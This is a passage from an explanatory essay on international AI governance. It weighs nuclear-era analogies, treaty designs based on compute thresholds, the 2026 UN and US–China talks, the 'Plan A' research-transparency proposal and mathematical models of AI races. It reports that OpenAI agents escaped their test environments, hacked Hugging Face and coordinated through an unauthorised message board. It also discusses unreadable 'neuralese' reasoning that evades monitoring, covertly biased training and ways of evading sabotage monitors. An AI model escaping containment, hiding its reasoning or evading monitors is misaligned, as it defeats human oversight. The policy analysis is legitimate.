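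A club could start with a few willing governments, which makes it the easiest of the three to set up. It could also share AI more safely than Eisenhower shared reactors, because a member that provides a model only as a service can cut off a customer that breaks the rules. India, by contrast, kept its Canadian reactor after breaking with its suppliers. The American order of June 2026 showed how quickly access can be cut off, and why a customer might not want to depend on such a service.

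A club's harder problem is how to deal with a rival it excludes. China already has its own frontier developers, so denying it chips might slow it down but would give it no reason to accept the club's rules. Boudreaux and colleagues, in a 2025 study that Hatz reviews, believe Moscow rejected the Baruch Plan because it saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. They argue that rivals will also see an AI proposal as unfair if it locks in one country's lead. Emery-Xu and colleagues add that a club of advanced states could deepen the division between rich and poor countries, a common complaint about the nuclear rules.

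The third design would stop everyone from developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people. Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, drafted it as a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). A coalition led by the United States and China would forbid anyone to train a model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, less than a tenth of what outside researchers estimate OpenAI used for GPT-4, released in 2023. The treaty would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes cheating harder to detect. People could keep using existing AI, and the ban would last until developers could proceed safely.

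This draft is closest to Gromyko's 1946 plan in putting a ban first, but it gives far more attention to verification because it assumes that the parties will not trust one another. It says the plan would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it now, but admits that the political will does not exist.

| | Exclusive laboratory (Hausenloy and colleagues) | Allied club (O'Keefe) | Halt (Scher and colleagues) |
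|---|---|---|---|
| What members pool | Researchers, compute and the models they produce | Rules for developers and control over the supply of chips | Monitoring |
| What they forbid | Advanced AI work anywhere else | Unregulated frontier work at home and chip sales to states outside | Large training runs and dangerous research, by anyone |
| Counterpart of uranium ore | Compute for large training runs | Advanced chips | AI chips in all but the smallest clusters |
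| Sign of a violation | A large training run outside the laboratory | Restricted chips in a country that has not accepted the rules | An unregistered cluster, or a registered one running a forbidden job |

### Compute in place of uranium

All three designs rely on compute, as the 1946 board relied on uranium, because nobody can do the dangerous work without it and because it is a physical thing that inspectors can count.

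The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would require owners to register any group of chips more powerful than sixteen H100s, a common AI chip made by the American company Nvidia. A short calculation explains why the limit can be so low. An H100 performs up to about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a well-run training job might achieve 40 percent of that. Sixteen of them would therefore take

10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds,

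or about five years, to reach the treaty's limit. A cheat in a hurry would need a much bigger site, which would use more electricity and require more chips to go missing from sales records.

Better methods can undo this. Suppose secret research cut the compute needed for a model of a given ability by two-thirds each year. After three years, a developer would need one twenty-seventh as much.

| Chips in a hidden cluster | Time to perform 10²⁴ operations | Time to train an equally able model after three years of better methods |
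|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 67 days |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 26 hours |
| 10,000 | 3 days | Under 3 hours |

Bomb designers also learned to use less fissile material, but physics limited how little they could use. Nobody knows how little compute a dangerous AI could need. A treaty that controlled only compute would have to keep lowering its threshold until it covered machines that ordinary businesses own. Scher and colleagues therefore want to ban some research too, although inspectors would find it much harder to detect a few people with a new idea than a building full of chips.

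Lawful data centres pose a second difficulty. Under the 1946 plan, any mine outside the authority's control would have been a violation in itself, but chips have far too many customers for an authority to own them all. A company can use the same machines to answer customers' questions in the morning and train a model in the afternoon, so an inspector has to find out what the machines are computing, which is the task the board had tried to avoid. This also brings back the transparency–security trade-off, because an inspector who can see that much may learn commercial or military secrets. Opening the research to rivals instead would expose even more.

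An authority would also start late. Large stocks of fissile material had undermined the 1946 plan by 1950, and companies have already sold large numbers of AI chips that no international register tracks. Nobody can withdraw the weights of open models once they are published. Improving a published model takes far less compute than training one from scratch, so the compute limit for further training would have to be much lower.

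### What governments called for in September 2026

In the UN General Assembly's main debate that month, 128 of 194 statements mentioned AI, compared with five delegations four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). In July, before the debate, AI agents built by OpenAI had broken out of their test environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models.

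On 21 September, 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission published a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They asked companies to accept mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when AI models reached certain levels of ability.

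The proposed institution is much weaker than any of the three designs. It would own nothing and ban nothing, and the signatories did not mention chips. They included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore, but not those of Britain, France, the United States or China. American and Chinese companies build nearly all frontier models.

The next day UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for the "responsible pacing" of AI in his farewell address to world leaders. Donald Trump told the same assembly that he opposed any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI. "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in," he said, as quoted in Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

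On 23 September the Security Council held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of frontier AI. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired it and said that AI must not advance faster than people's ability to understand, assess and control the risks. The Russian delegate wanted each state to set its own controls, and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that rapid progress was no reason to pause (尚 and 谭, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, 2026). Kratsios also warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

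The heads of two American companies asked for more international cooperation than their government would accept. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted common international standards for measuring frontier models' capabilities and fast reporting of incidents. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and evaluation and verification systems that would let states assess frontier models. Governments could join a narrow ban without giving up a lead, but it would be hard to verify because the same model can help both a vaccine researcher and a weapon maker.

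Some campaigners thought these proposals too mild. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026), writing as head of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology, demanded that every country license AI companies and halt the most dangerous work. His main example was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better ones. He also wanted countries to bar companies that failed basic safety requirements from their markets. This would give governments without frontier developers some influence over American and Chinese companies if enough large markets acted together.

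In 1946 the United States, which had a monopoly on the atomic bomb, proposed an international authority, and the Soviet Union objected to the terms. In 2026 the United States has the strongest AI companies and refuses to support an authority, while most of the governments asking for one have no leading developer to place under it. These governments therefore have less to offer than Truman, who could offer to give up the American lead. They can open or close their markets, and a few, such as the Netherlands, make equipment that chip factories need.

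### What the United States and China agreed

Meanwhile, the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, had just held their first AI dialogue, Roytburg (2026) reported on 24 September in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. After a three-day summit in Washington, they announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a further round of talks in November. The White House labels both "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI of any kind, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The two countries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, reports that the summit produced no major breakthrough, although some experts thought the new working groups could keep problems from escalating.

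Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen in November. Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on AI safety, while Trump repeated his opposition to global rules (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

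None of these agreements limits what either country may build, and neither government has announced any inspections. The absence of limits and announced inspections probably made the agreements possible. Each side decides what to report through the incident channel, so neither has to reveal anything against its will. The channel will therefore help with an accident that both governments want to contain, but very little with a programme that one of them wants to hide.

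Guterres kept asking for more, telling the Security Council on 24 November that countries should agree on common baselines for frontier systems and common ways to verify risks, and work towards a framework with independent oversight (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

### Whether the nuclear analogy misleads

In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, published a week after the Security Council meeting, Gibbons (2026) argued that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. Gibbons thinks writers have neglected three parts of the comparison: who controls the technology, how nuclear safety compares with AI safety, and the idea of an AI Manhattan Project.

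Gibbons finds the nuclear analogy partly useful for thinking about command. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can likewise decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions of people. Members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's power to use nuclear weapons first. But unlike a nuclear launch, which kills directly, a released model does its harm later, when other people misuse it. Requiring a second person's approval might therefore stop a reckless release, but it would not prevent misuse that neither person foresaw.

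Nuclear safety is a weak comparison for AI safety, for a reason that Zaidi and Dafoe gave in 2021. Engineers can expect a locked warhead to stay as they left it, but an AI system may not. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped the environments meant to contain them and coordinated through an unauthorised message board. A plan that treats AI only as a dangerous material to guard would miss this kind of failure.

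Officials' favourite part of the nuclear analogy is the Manhattan Project. Gibbons cites a 2024 report to Congress that recommended a similar programme for "racing to and acquiring" advanced AI, and an energy secretary who called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". The history should make them more cautious, because the Americans raced against a German effort that never became an industrial programme, and their monopoly on the bomb lasted only four years. Gibbons wants to give the US government time to address the threats from advanced AI, and a race would take that time away.

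The best reply comes from Hatz's 2025 review of 43 works. Critics in that literature object that AI is a general-purpose technology, that it is digital and hard to detect, that private companies develop it, that experts disagree about the risks, and that it is changing fast and unpredictably. Hatz accepts that the differences are large but finds that most uses of the analogy do not depend on close similarity, which is needed only for transferring a policy directly. Researchers borrow terms and theories from nuclear strategy to describe how rivals behave, including where AI rivals would behave differently. They also look for policies that would fail for AI, and cite the plans of 1946 to show that serious people have considered ambitious schemes before.

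The works Hatz reviews support very different policies, so accepting the nuclear analogy does not commit anyone to a particular one. Most scholars reject the term "arms race" for AI competition as a whole, because AI is not a single weapon. Stafford and colleagues nevertheless base their model of AI competition partly on an arms race, and find that spending on safety can increase the danger if it encourages developers to release immature systems sooner. Hendrycks and colleagues propose a form of deterrence instead of an international authority. Each power would know that its rivals could attack its AI infrastructure if it tried to dominate them.

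Hatz's defence is convincing for research of this kind. It is less convincing for the officials Gibbons criticises, because a government that wants its own Manhattan Project is copying a policy directly. Hatz also argues that because policymakers already use the analogy, scholars should keep examining it critically, as Gibbons's article does.

Boudreaux and colleagues' comparison of the Baruch Plan with the Non-Proliferation Treaty is the most troubling work in the review for supporters of an international authority. They argue that the treaty became possible only once the United States and the Soviet Union were each vulnerable to the other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading. They expect no similar agreement on AI until the major powers share a view of what a stable balance would look like. If Zaidi and Dafoe are right that the value of better AI never levels off, that shared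 view could take a long time to develop.

LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks, and that the same was true of nuclear weapons. Testing rules and incident reports would burden a developer far less than a halt, which weakens the usual objection that a country that restrains its own companies may fall behind its rivals. Any of the three designs would also need national laws to carry it out. In 1946 the American government owned the plants it offered to hand over. It would now have to compel private companies to open their data centres to inspectors or to stop a training run, and it could not credibly promise another country either step without the legal power to enforce it.

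## Proposals to open AI research to rivals

An authority that only counted chips could miss a secret discovery that made dangerous work possible with only a few chips. *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a small American research group, addresses this problem by opening the research. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to "Plan A", under which they let each other and everyone else see nearly all AI research, which the group calls total research transparency. The two countries then slow down together and reach superintelligence in 2040, about ten years later than if they had raced.

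The group recommends Plan A but gives it only a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening in some form, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's six authors, says he would expect roughly a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe even under Plan A, but he recommends it because he thinks every alternative is worse.

The idea of opening research to rivals is much older. Ashutosh Jogalekar's essay *What Would an AI Treaty Between Countries Look Like?*, which predates Plan A, begins with Niels Bohr, who wanted to tell the Soviet Union about the atomic bomb project before anyone used the bomb. Bohr expected detailed technical exchange to come only as part of a later agreement, whereas under Plan A companies would publish their know-how as soon as the system was running.

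### Who would see what

The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, a supplement to the scenario, divides data centres into two kinds. Service centres run approved models for customers and stay largely private, so nobody would publish a person's conversations with a chatbot. Research centres train new models and run experiments, and almost everything in them would be open. Companies would still own and operate the research centres, but on shared campuses with American and Chinese auditors and monitoring devices. Each company would record its work there in two databases:

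- A closed database would hold the weights, some of the training data and a few other sensitive items. No human could look inside it, not even the researchers who had trained the model.
- An open database would hold the code, the instructions that researchers gave to models and the reasoning that models wrote down. Anyone could request material from it, and a copy of whatever left the site would go into a free public record.

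Outsiders could also rent machines on the campus and have the same access as a company's own scientists. An academic could run an experiment on a half-trained model, or ask an AI to search the logs and write a report.

To make weights hard to steal, the sites would limit outgoing data to about one megabyte a second and auction the bandwidth. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, claims in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that smuggling out a model over the network would take decades. That seems too optimistic. A ten-terabyte model would take about four months if it used all the bandwidth, so the limit would mainly give guards time to notice a theft.

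Open research centres would be of little use if either country could do its dangerous work elsewhere. The two governments would therefore take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace existing chips through sales records and electricity use, and move nearly all of them to sites that both could audit. Astral Codex Ten reports the group's estimate that the governments could find 98.5 percent of existing chips. The monitoring equipment does not exist yet, but Alexander expects it to take one or two years to develop. 80,000 Hours puts the initial cost at a few billion dollars, and the later cost at 0.1 to 1 percent of the price of each new data centre.

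### From seeing research to banning it

Suppose a Chinese company tries a training method that makes its models harder to monitor. The experiment appears in the logs, where American competitors, academics and both governments can study it. If they find the method dangerous, American and Chinese officials discuss it and may agree to ban it in both countries. Each government then enforces the ban on its own companies, and anyone can check the logs to see whether the companies comply.

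The group's example is "neuralese", researchers' term for model reasoning in numbers that people cannot read. Today's leading models mostly reason in words, so a developer has some chance of noticing a dangerous plan. Many researchers would like models to keep reasoning in words, but each company has a reason to explore neuralese in case a competitor does so first. With open logs, a company could see that nobody else was working on neuralese, and it would gain little by starting because competitors could copy any success immediately.

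This works well if people recognise the danger early and governments act quickly. A reader in a public discussion of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* doubted that they would. In the reader's example, an Indian company publishes a vague paper about training data that also makes its model subtly more capable. American regulators, with only 200 staff and many other complaints to handle, take months to notice the problem. By then companies in Europe and the United States have copied the technique, and the president has to decide whether the matter is worth a diplomatic crisis. The reader thought governments would be much better at controlling chips and factories than ideas. The AI Futures Project hopes that AI assistants will help officials keep up, but the assistants would not make it easier to persuade another country to give up something profitable.

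Kokotajlo expects officials to work out such problems through constant contact. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), he compares this to the Second World War, when American and Soviet staffs planned campaigns together despite their mutual distrust. The comparison is less encouraging than he makes it sound, because the Americans hid the bomb project from Moscow, and Plan A would require rivals to share the kind of technology that the wartime allies kept secret.

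### Why the leaders would let others catch up

Under Plan A, companies that had fallen behind could copy the leaders' methods, and the slower pace would give them time to do so. The group expects dozens of companies around the world to reach the frontier. It counts this as a benefit, though most leading governments would see it as the plan's main drawback. The group fears that if only one or two companies had the most capable AI, their executives or a president could use it to take power. A developer might, for example, secretly train a model to favour its owner in a political crisis. If every step of the training were public, outsiders could find the evidence, and customers could switch to an equally good model from another country.

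The group also thinks the American lead is worth less than it appears. It doesn't expect the winner of a race to be far ahead, or to slow down voluntarily for safety. A list of policy ideas in the newsletter Import AI (2026) includes extending the lead to give the United States more time to manage the risks of AI systems that do AI research. Under Plan A, the United States would instead gain time by giving up much of its lead in return for an agreement that also slowed China.

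China would have a clear reason to accept, since it is behind and the agreement would let it catch up. But one reader objected that the group treats China as a single actor, when a deal that made ordinary Chinese people much richer might still weaken the leaders who had to sign it. The group answered that those leaders would be in greater danger if the United States reached superintelligence first. That may be true, but China's leaders would have to believe it before they opened their data centres to American auditors.

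If the agreement collapsed, each side would want to deny the other the chips it had gained in the meantime. The group therefore suggests building new American data centres in Mongolia and new Chinese ones in Canada, so that each country could destroy the other's machines without attacking its territory. Remote switches could serve the same purpose. The Acheson–Lilienthal board had proposed spreading nuclear plants among countries for a similar reason. Under Plan A, however, only the chips could be taken back, because a country that left the agreement would keep every method it had learned.

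### Cotra's assessment

In *Total research transparency would be nice*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) considered the plan from an auditor's point of view. She works at METR, which evaluates AI models, and had just helped write a report on the risk that developers could lose control of their systems. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had all answered questions for the report.

The auditors had to decide in advance which dangers to ask about and show that each question was relevant to them. They could ask whether a company used neuralese, and all four companies said they did not, but they could not ask for a detailed description of a company's training process. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, companies could remove whatever they wanted from the published report, and for months only a small group inside METR could discuss the evidence. When the auditors later spoke to more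 of their peers, they learned of many considerations they had missed.

Cotra argues that total research transparency would let scientists look at the evidence first and work out afterwards what mattered. Regulators would not have to foresee every loophole, because competing companies would understand what a developer was doing and could object at once. But she calls the proposal "a very tall order", because companies would have to give up enormously valuable intellectual property and the United States would lose much of its lead over China. She expects a more limited system of outside audits, which it is METR's job to develop, but thinks anything less than total transparency would make powerful AI systems harder to trust.

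Cotra's experience is good evidence that audits by questionnaire are weak, but it does less to show that everyone needs to see the research. Auditors who worked inside the companies and could read everything would avoid many of the problems she describes, and she is enthusiastic about more audits of this kind. These auditors would still be a small group and could miss what a larger one would notice.

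### Dangerous methods and secret projects

The group considered three alternatives to total transparency and made rough guesses about how much of the progress in methods would leak under each. Its members acknowledge that they are not security experts.

| Option | Who sees the research | Share of new methods that would leak |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Almost everyone | About 67% |
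| Filtered transparency | Researchers and auditors on a secure site, while the public reads approved reports | About 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Researchers and auditors who may not leave the site or send messages out | About 14% |
| Shutdown | Nobody, because large-scale research stops | No estimate |

The first figure is below 100 percent because some progress consists of large sets of training data, which would stay in the closed database. The second is high because researchers would remember ideas after they went home. If these guesses are about right, filtered transparency would protect far fewer secrets than one might expect from its guarded sites. The group prefers total transparency because it worries more about bad regulation than about secret projects.

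Publishing dangerous methods would be much harder to defend if one of them let somebody build a superintelligence on modest hardware. One reader, who thought researchers would probably find such a method, wanted to restrict advanced research to people with security clearances, punish them for sharing it, and have China and the United States place officials in each other's laboratories. Another replied that both governments would then know the method, and each could use it without the other knowing. The group was open to tighter restrictions if governments had the will to impose them, but feared that limiting what researchers could say would make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

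Another objection was that people could use new methods to improve open-weight models they had already downloaded, which no auditor could reach. The group's main protection against this and other leaks is for regulators to slow the search for better methods, so that there are fewer to leak. AI would then improve mainly because companies used more chips, which are harder to copy than methods. But the group concedes that safety research will probably produce some better methods as a side effect.

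Secret projects would benefit from everything the open projects published while publishing nothing themselves. *AI 2040* describes a scenario in which China hides chips equivalent to about 500,000 H100s. The world has the equivalent of about 200 million H100s at that point, half of them used for AI research, so the open projects have about 200 times as much computing power as the secret one. *AI 2040* estimates that the secret project would need more than ten years to reach superintelligence, even though it can read nearly all the published research.

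That result depends on methods improving slowly. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given model by a factor of 27, the secret project could do work that had once required more than an eighth of all the research chips in the world. The estimate of hidden chips is also uncertain. In a discussion under *Additional research for Plan A*, a reader cites the group's median estimate of 1.5 million H100 equivalents, three times the number in the scenario. The group points out that this estimate does not account for the chance that spies would find the chips. It also says its members had different intuitions about secret projects and that further research could improve the analysis considerably.

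Tom Davidson, another critic, worries that countries could quickly redirect the open chips to dangerous research if the rules broke down. The plan would add huge amounts of compute while keeping most of it away from such research, a situation he calls "dry tinder". The proposed data centres in Mongolia and Canada are partly an answer to this, but they would work only if each side destroyed the other's machines in time. The group acknowledges that limiting chips instead of methods would reduce the problem and be easier to enforce.

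### The loss of a reason to invest

A company that had to publish every improvement could no longer profit from keeping it secret. One reader warned that investment in research would fall, or that companies would turn to methods that worked only with their own data or hardware. The group welcomed the prospect of lower investment, because it wants new methods to arrive more slowly. It admits that Plan A would cut AI companies' profits dramatically, and that the leading companies and much of the American executive branch would probably oppose it.

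Transparency might not slow research as much as the group hopes. The first company to use a method could still profit from it while others caught up. Scientists also like to publish, so a company that let them might find it easier to recruit. When an interviewer raised this second argument with Romeo Dean, who also co-wrote the scenario, he agreed that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulation. This weakens the claim that openness would remove the incentive to race, and makes the plan depend more on governments agreeing to bans and enforcing them.

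Séb Krier, who has worked on AI for the British government, objected to giving governments that role. He argued that states had committed more of history's horrors than companies, and that monitoring devices and powers to shut down computers could become tools of repression. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* reproduces much of his criticism and replies that an American president can already take control of a company in an emergency or block its exports, and that publishing the research would let courts and voters see how officials used their powers. This answer is reasonable for a country with independent courts but less convincing for China, where citizens could read the logs but would have little power to act on them.

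Krier also cited research suggesting that, since about 2018, better methods have mattered less relative to more compute. If so, the leading companies would lose less by publishing their methods than they fear. Publishing would also help other companies less in catching up, because they would still need the chips.

Total transparency could also discourage some safety work. The group expects that a company might avoid testing its models for bad behaviour if it could not keep embarrassing results private. Regulators could require the tests, but the outcome would then again depend on regulation.

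### Sharing only safety methods

Rivals could also share much less by cooperating only on some kinds of safety research. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Ben Bucknall and colleagues (2025) examined which kinds the United States and China could work on together without advancing dangerous capabilities, exposing sensitive information or giving a rival an opportunity to do harm. They found two areas that might be suitable: ways to verify what others are doing with AI, and shared protocols for developers to follow.

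The same three questions apply to other kinds of safety research. The table lists those two areas first, then others in order of how much cooperation would reveal about a country's AI capabilities.

| Area | Example | What a rival could learn about capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Shared protocols | When to report an incident | Very little, because a procedure need not describe any model |
| Verification | A device that checks how a data centre uses its chips | Little about the models, though possibly weaknesses in the device or the chips |
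| Testing | An exam on hacking or biological weapons | What a model can do, if the partners share results, and which dangerous skills to train for, if they share the questions |
| Monitoring | A second AI that watches the first for signs of sabotage | How a developer uses its models and how someone might evade its defences |
| Training models to behave well | Methods that make a model follow instructions | A great deal, because the work requires details of training and can make the model more useful |

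The last row has a well-known precedent. Safety researchers helped develop the technique of training models on human judgments of their answers, which then helped turn language models into commercially successful chatbots. American officials faced a similar choice over whether to share the coded locks on nuclear weapons. They could describe the locks in general terms but could not build them into a rival's warhead without exposing secrets.

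The United States would give up very little by cooperating in the first two areas, so such cooperation is far more likely than Plan A. It would not stop either country from racing. But Plan A could not work without verification devices both sides trusted, and American and Chinese engineers could start developing them before their governments agreed on any limits.

### Two models of a race

Both proposals assume that rivals become safer when they know more about each other's work. *Racing to the Precipice* (Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, 2013) gives a reason to doubt this, based on a mathematical model of teams competing to build the first powerful AI.

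Each team has a capability, c, which chance sets somewhere between zero and a maximum, μ. It then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow it down, so the team with the highest value of

c − s

finishes first. The winner's AI is safe with probability s, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. Each team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between the teams. When e is 1, a team would be no happier with a rival's safe victory than with a disaster.

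With two teams, the best choice depends on what they know, although s can never exceed 1:

- If neither knows any capability, including its own, each chooses s = μ/2e.
- If each knows only its own, it chooses s = c/(1 + e).
- If both know both, the leader chooses s = (its lead)/e.

Suppose two teams are bitter enemies (e = 1) and capabilities can range from 0 to 2. Team A has 1.5 and Team B has 1.2. If neither team knows either capability, both choose complete safety, because cutting corners would not improve their chances of winning by enough to justify the risk. If each knows only its own capability, A chooses a safety level of 0.75 and B chooses 0.6, so A wins by 0.75 to 0.6 with a 25 percent chance of disaster. If both teams know both capabilities, B is ready to drop all its precautions and score 1.2, so A can choose a safety level of at most 0.3 if it is to stay ahead.

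| What the teams know | Safety that A chooses | Chance of disaster in this race | Average chance over all possible pairs of capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither capability | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 0.75 | 25% | 33% |
| Both capabilities | 0.3 | 70% | 42% |

Knowledge can also make the race safer. If A's capability were 1.8 and B's were 0.5, A would see that it was too far ahead to lose and would choose complete safety. AI companies already know a good deal about their own capabilities, so the relevant comparison for Plan A is between the last two rows, and under other assumptions, knowing the rival's capability can lower the risk. With capabilities between 0 and 1 and e = 0.5, the same formulas give an average chance of disaster of 56 percent when teams know only their own capabilities and 42 percent when they also know their rival's.

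Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, changed the rule for winning so that a team that performs better is more likely to win but can still lose. They call a race more decisive if a small lead raises the chance of winning by more, and they find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. Rivals who learn through disclosure that they are far apart may compete less and take more care, but those who learn that they are close may cut corners to win. Whether disclosure helps on average therefore depends on how likely large gaps are and how decisive the race is.

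The models differ mainly in how a lead affects the chance of winning. Armstrong and his colleagues describe a race in which the slightest lead guarantees victory. Suppose instead that A and B, with capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2, need a lead of 0.5 to be certain of winning, and that smaller leads improve their odds in proportion. If both know everything, A now chooses a safety level of 0.6 and B chooses 0.4, and the chance of disaster falls from 70 to 48 percent. B can no longer be sure of overtaking A by cutting safety a little more, so both have less reason to cut it.

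Besides changing what rivals know, Plan A would narrow the gap between them by sharing methods. In the first model, a narrower gap is dangerous because the leader's safety equals its lead divided by e, and so falls to zero when the teams are level. But sharing would also make victory less valuable, since the loser could copy the winner's methods, and this works like a reduction in e. If both the lead and e fell to a tenth of their former values, the leader would be as careful as before.

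Neither model allows rivals to agree on a minimum level of safety and check that they are keeping to it, although this is the central purpose of Plan A. If A and B both had to choose a safety level of at least 0.9, the chance of disaster could not exceed 10 percent, however close they were. The models therefore suggest that governments should have enforceable rules in place before publishing the leaders' methods. If governments published first and then failed to agree on rules, the rivals would be closer together and nothing would stop them from neglecting safety.

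Sharing only safety methods works better in the first model, if the methods do not also increase capabilities. Suppose both teams know everything and a shared method halves how much precautions slow them down. A can then raise its safety level from 0.3 to 0.6 without falling behind B, and the chance of disaster falls from 70 to 40 percent. But if the method also raises B's capability from 1.2 to 1.4, A can maintain a safety level of only 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises to 80 percent.
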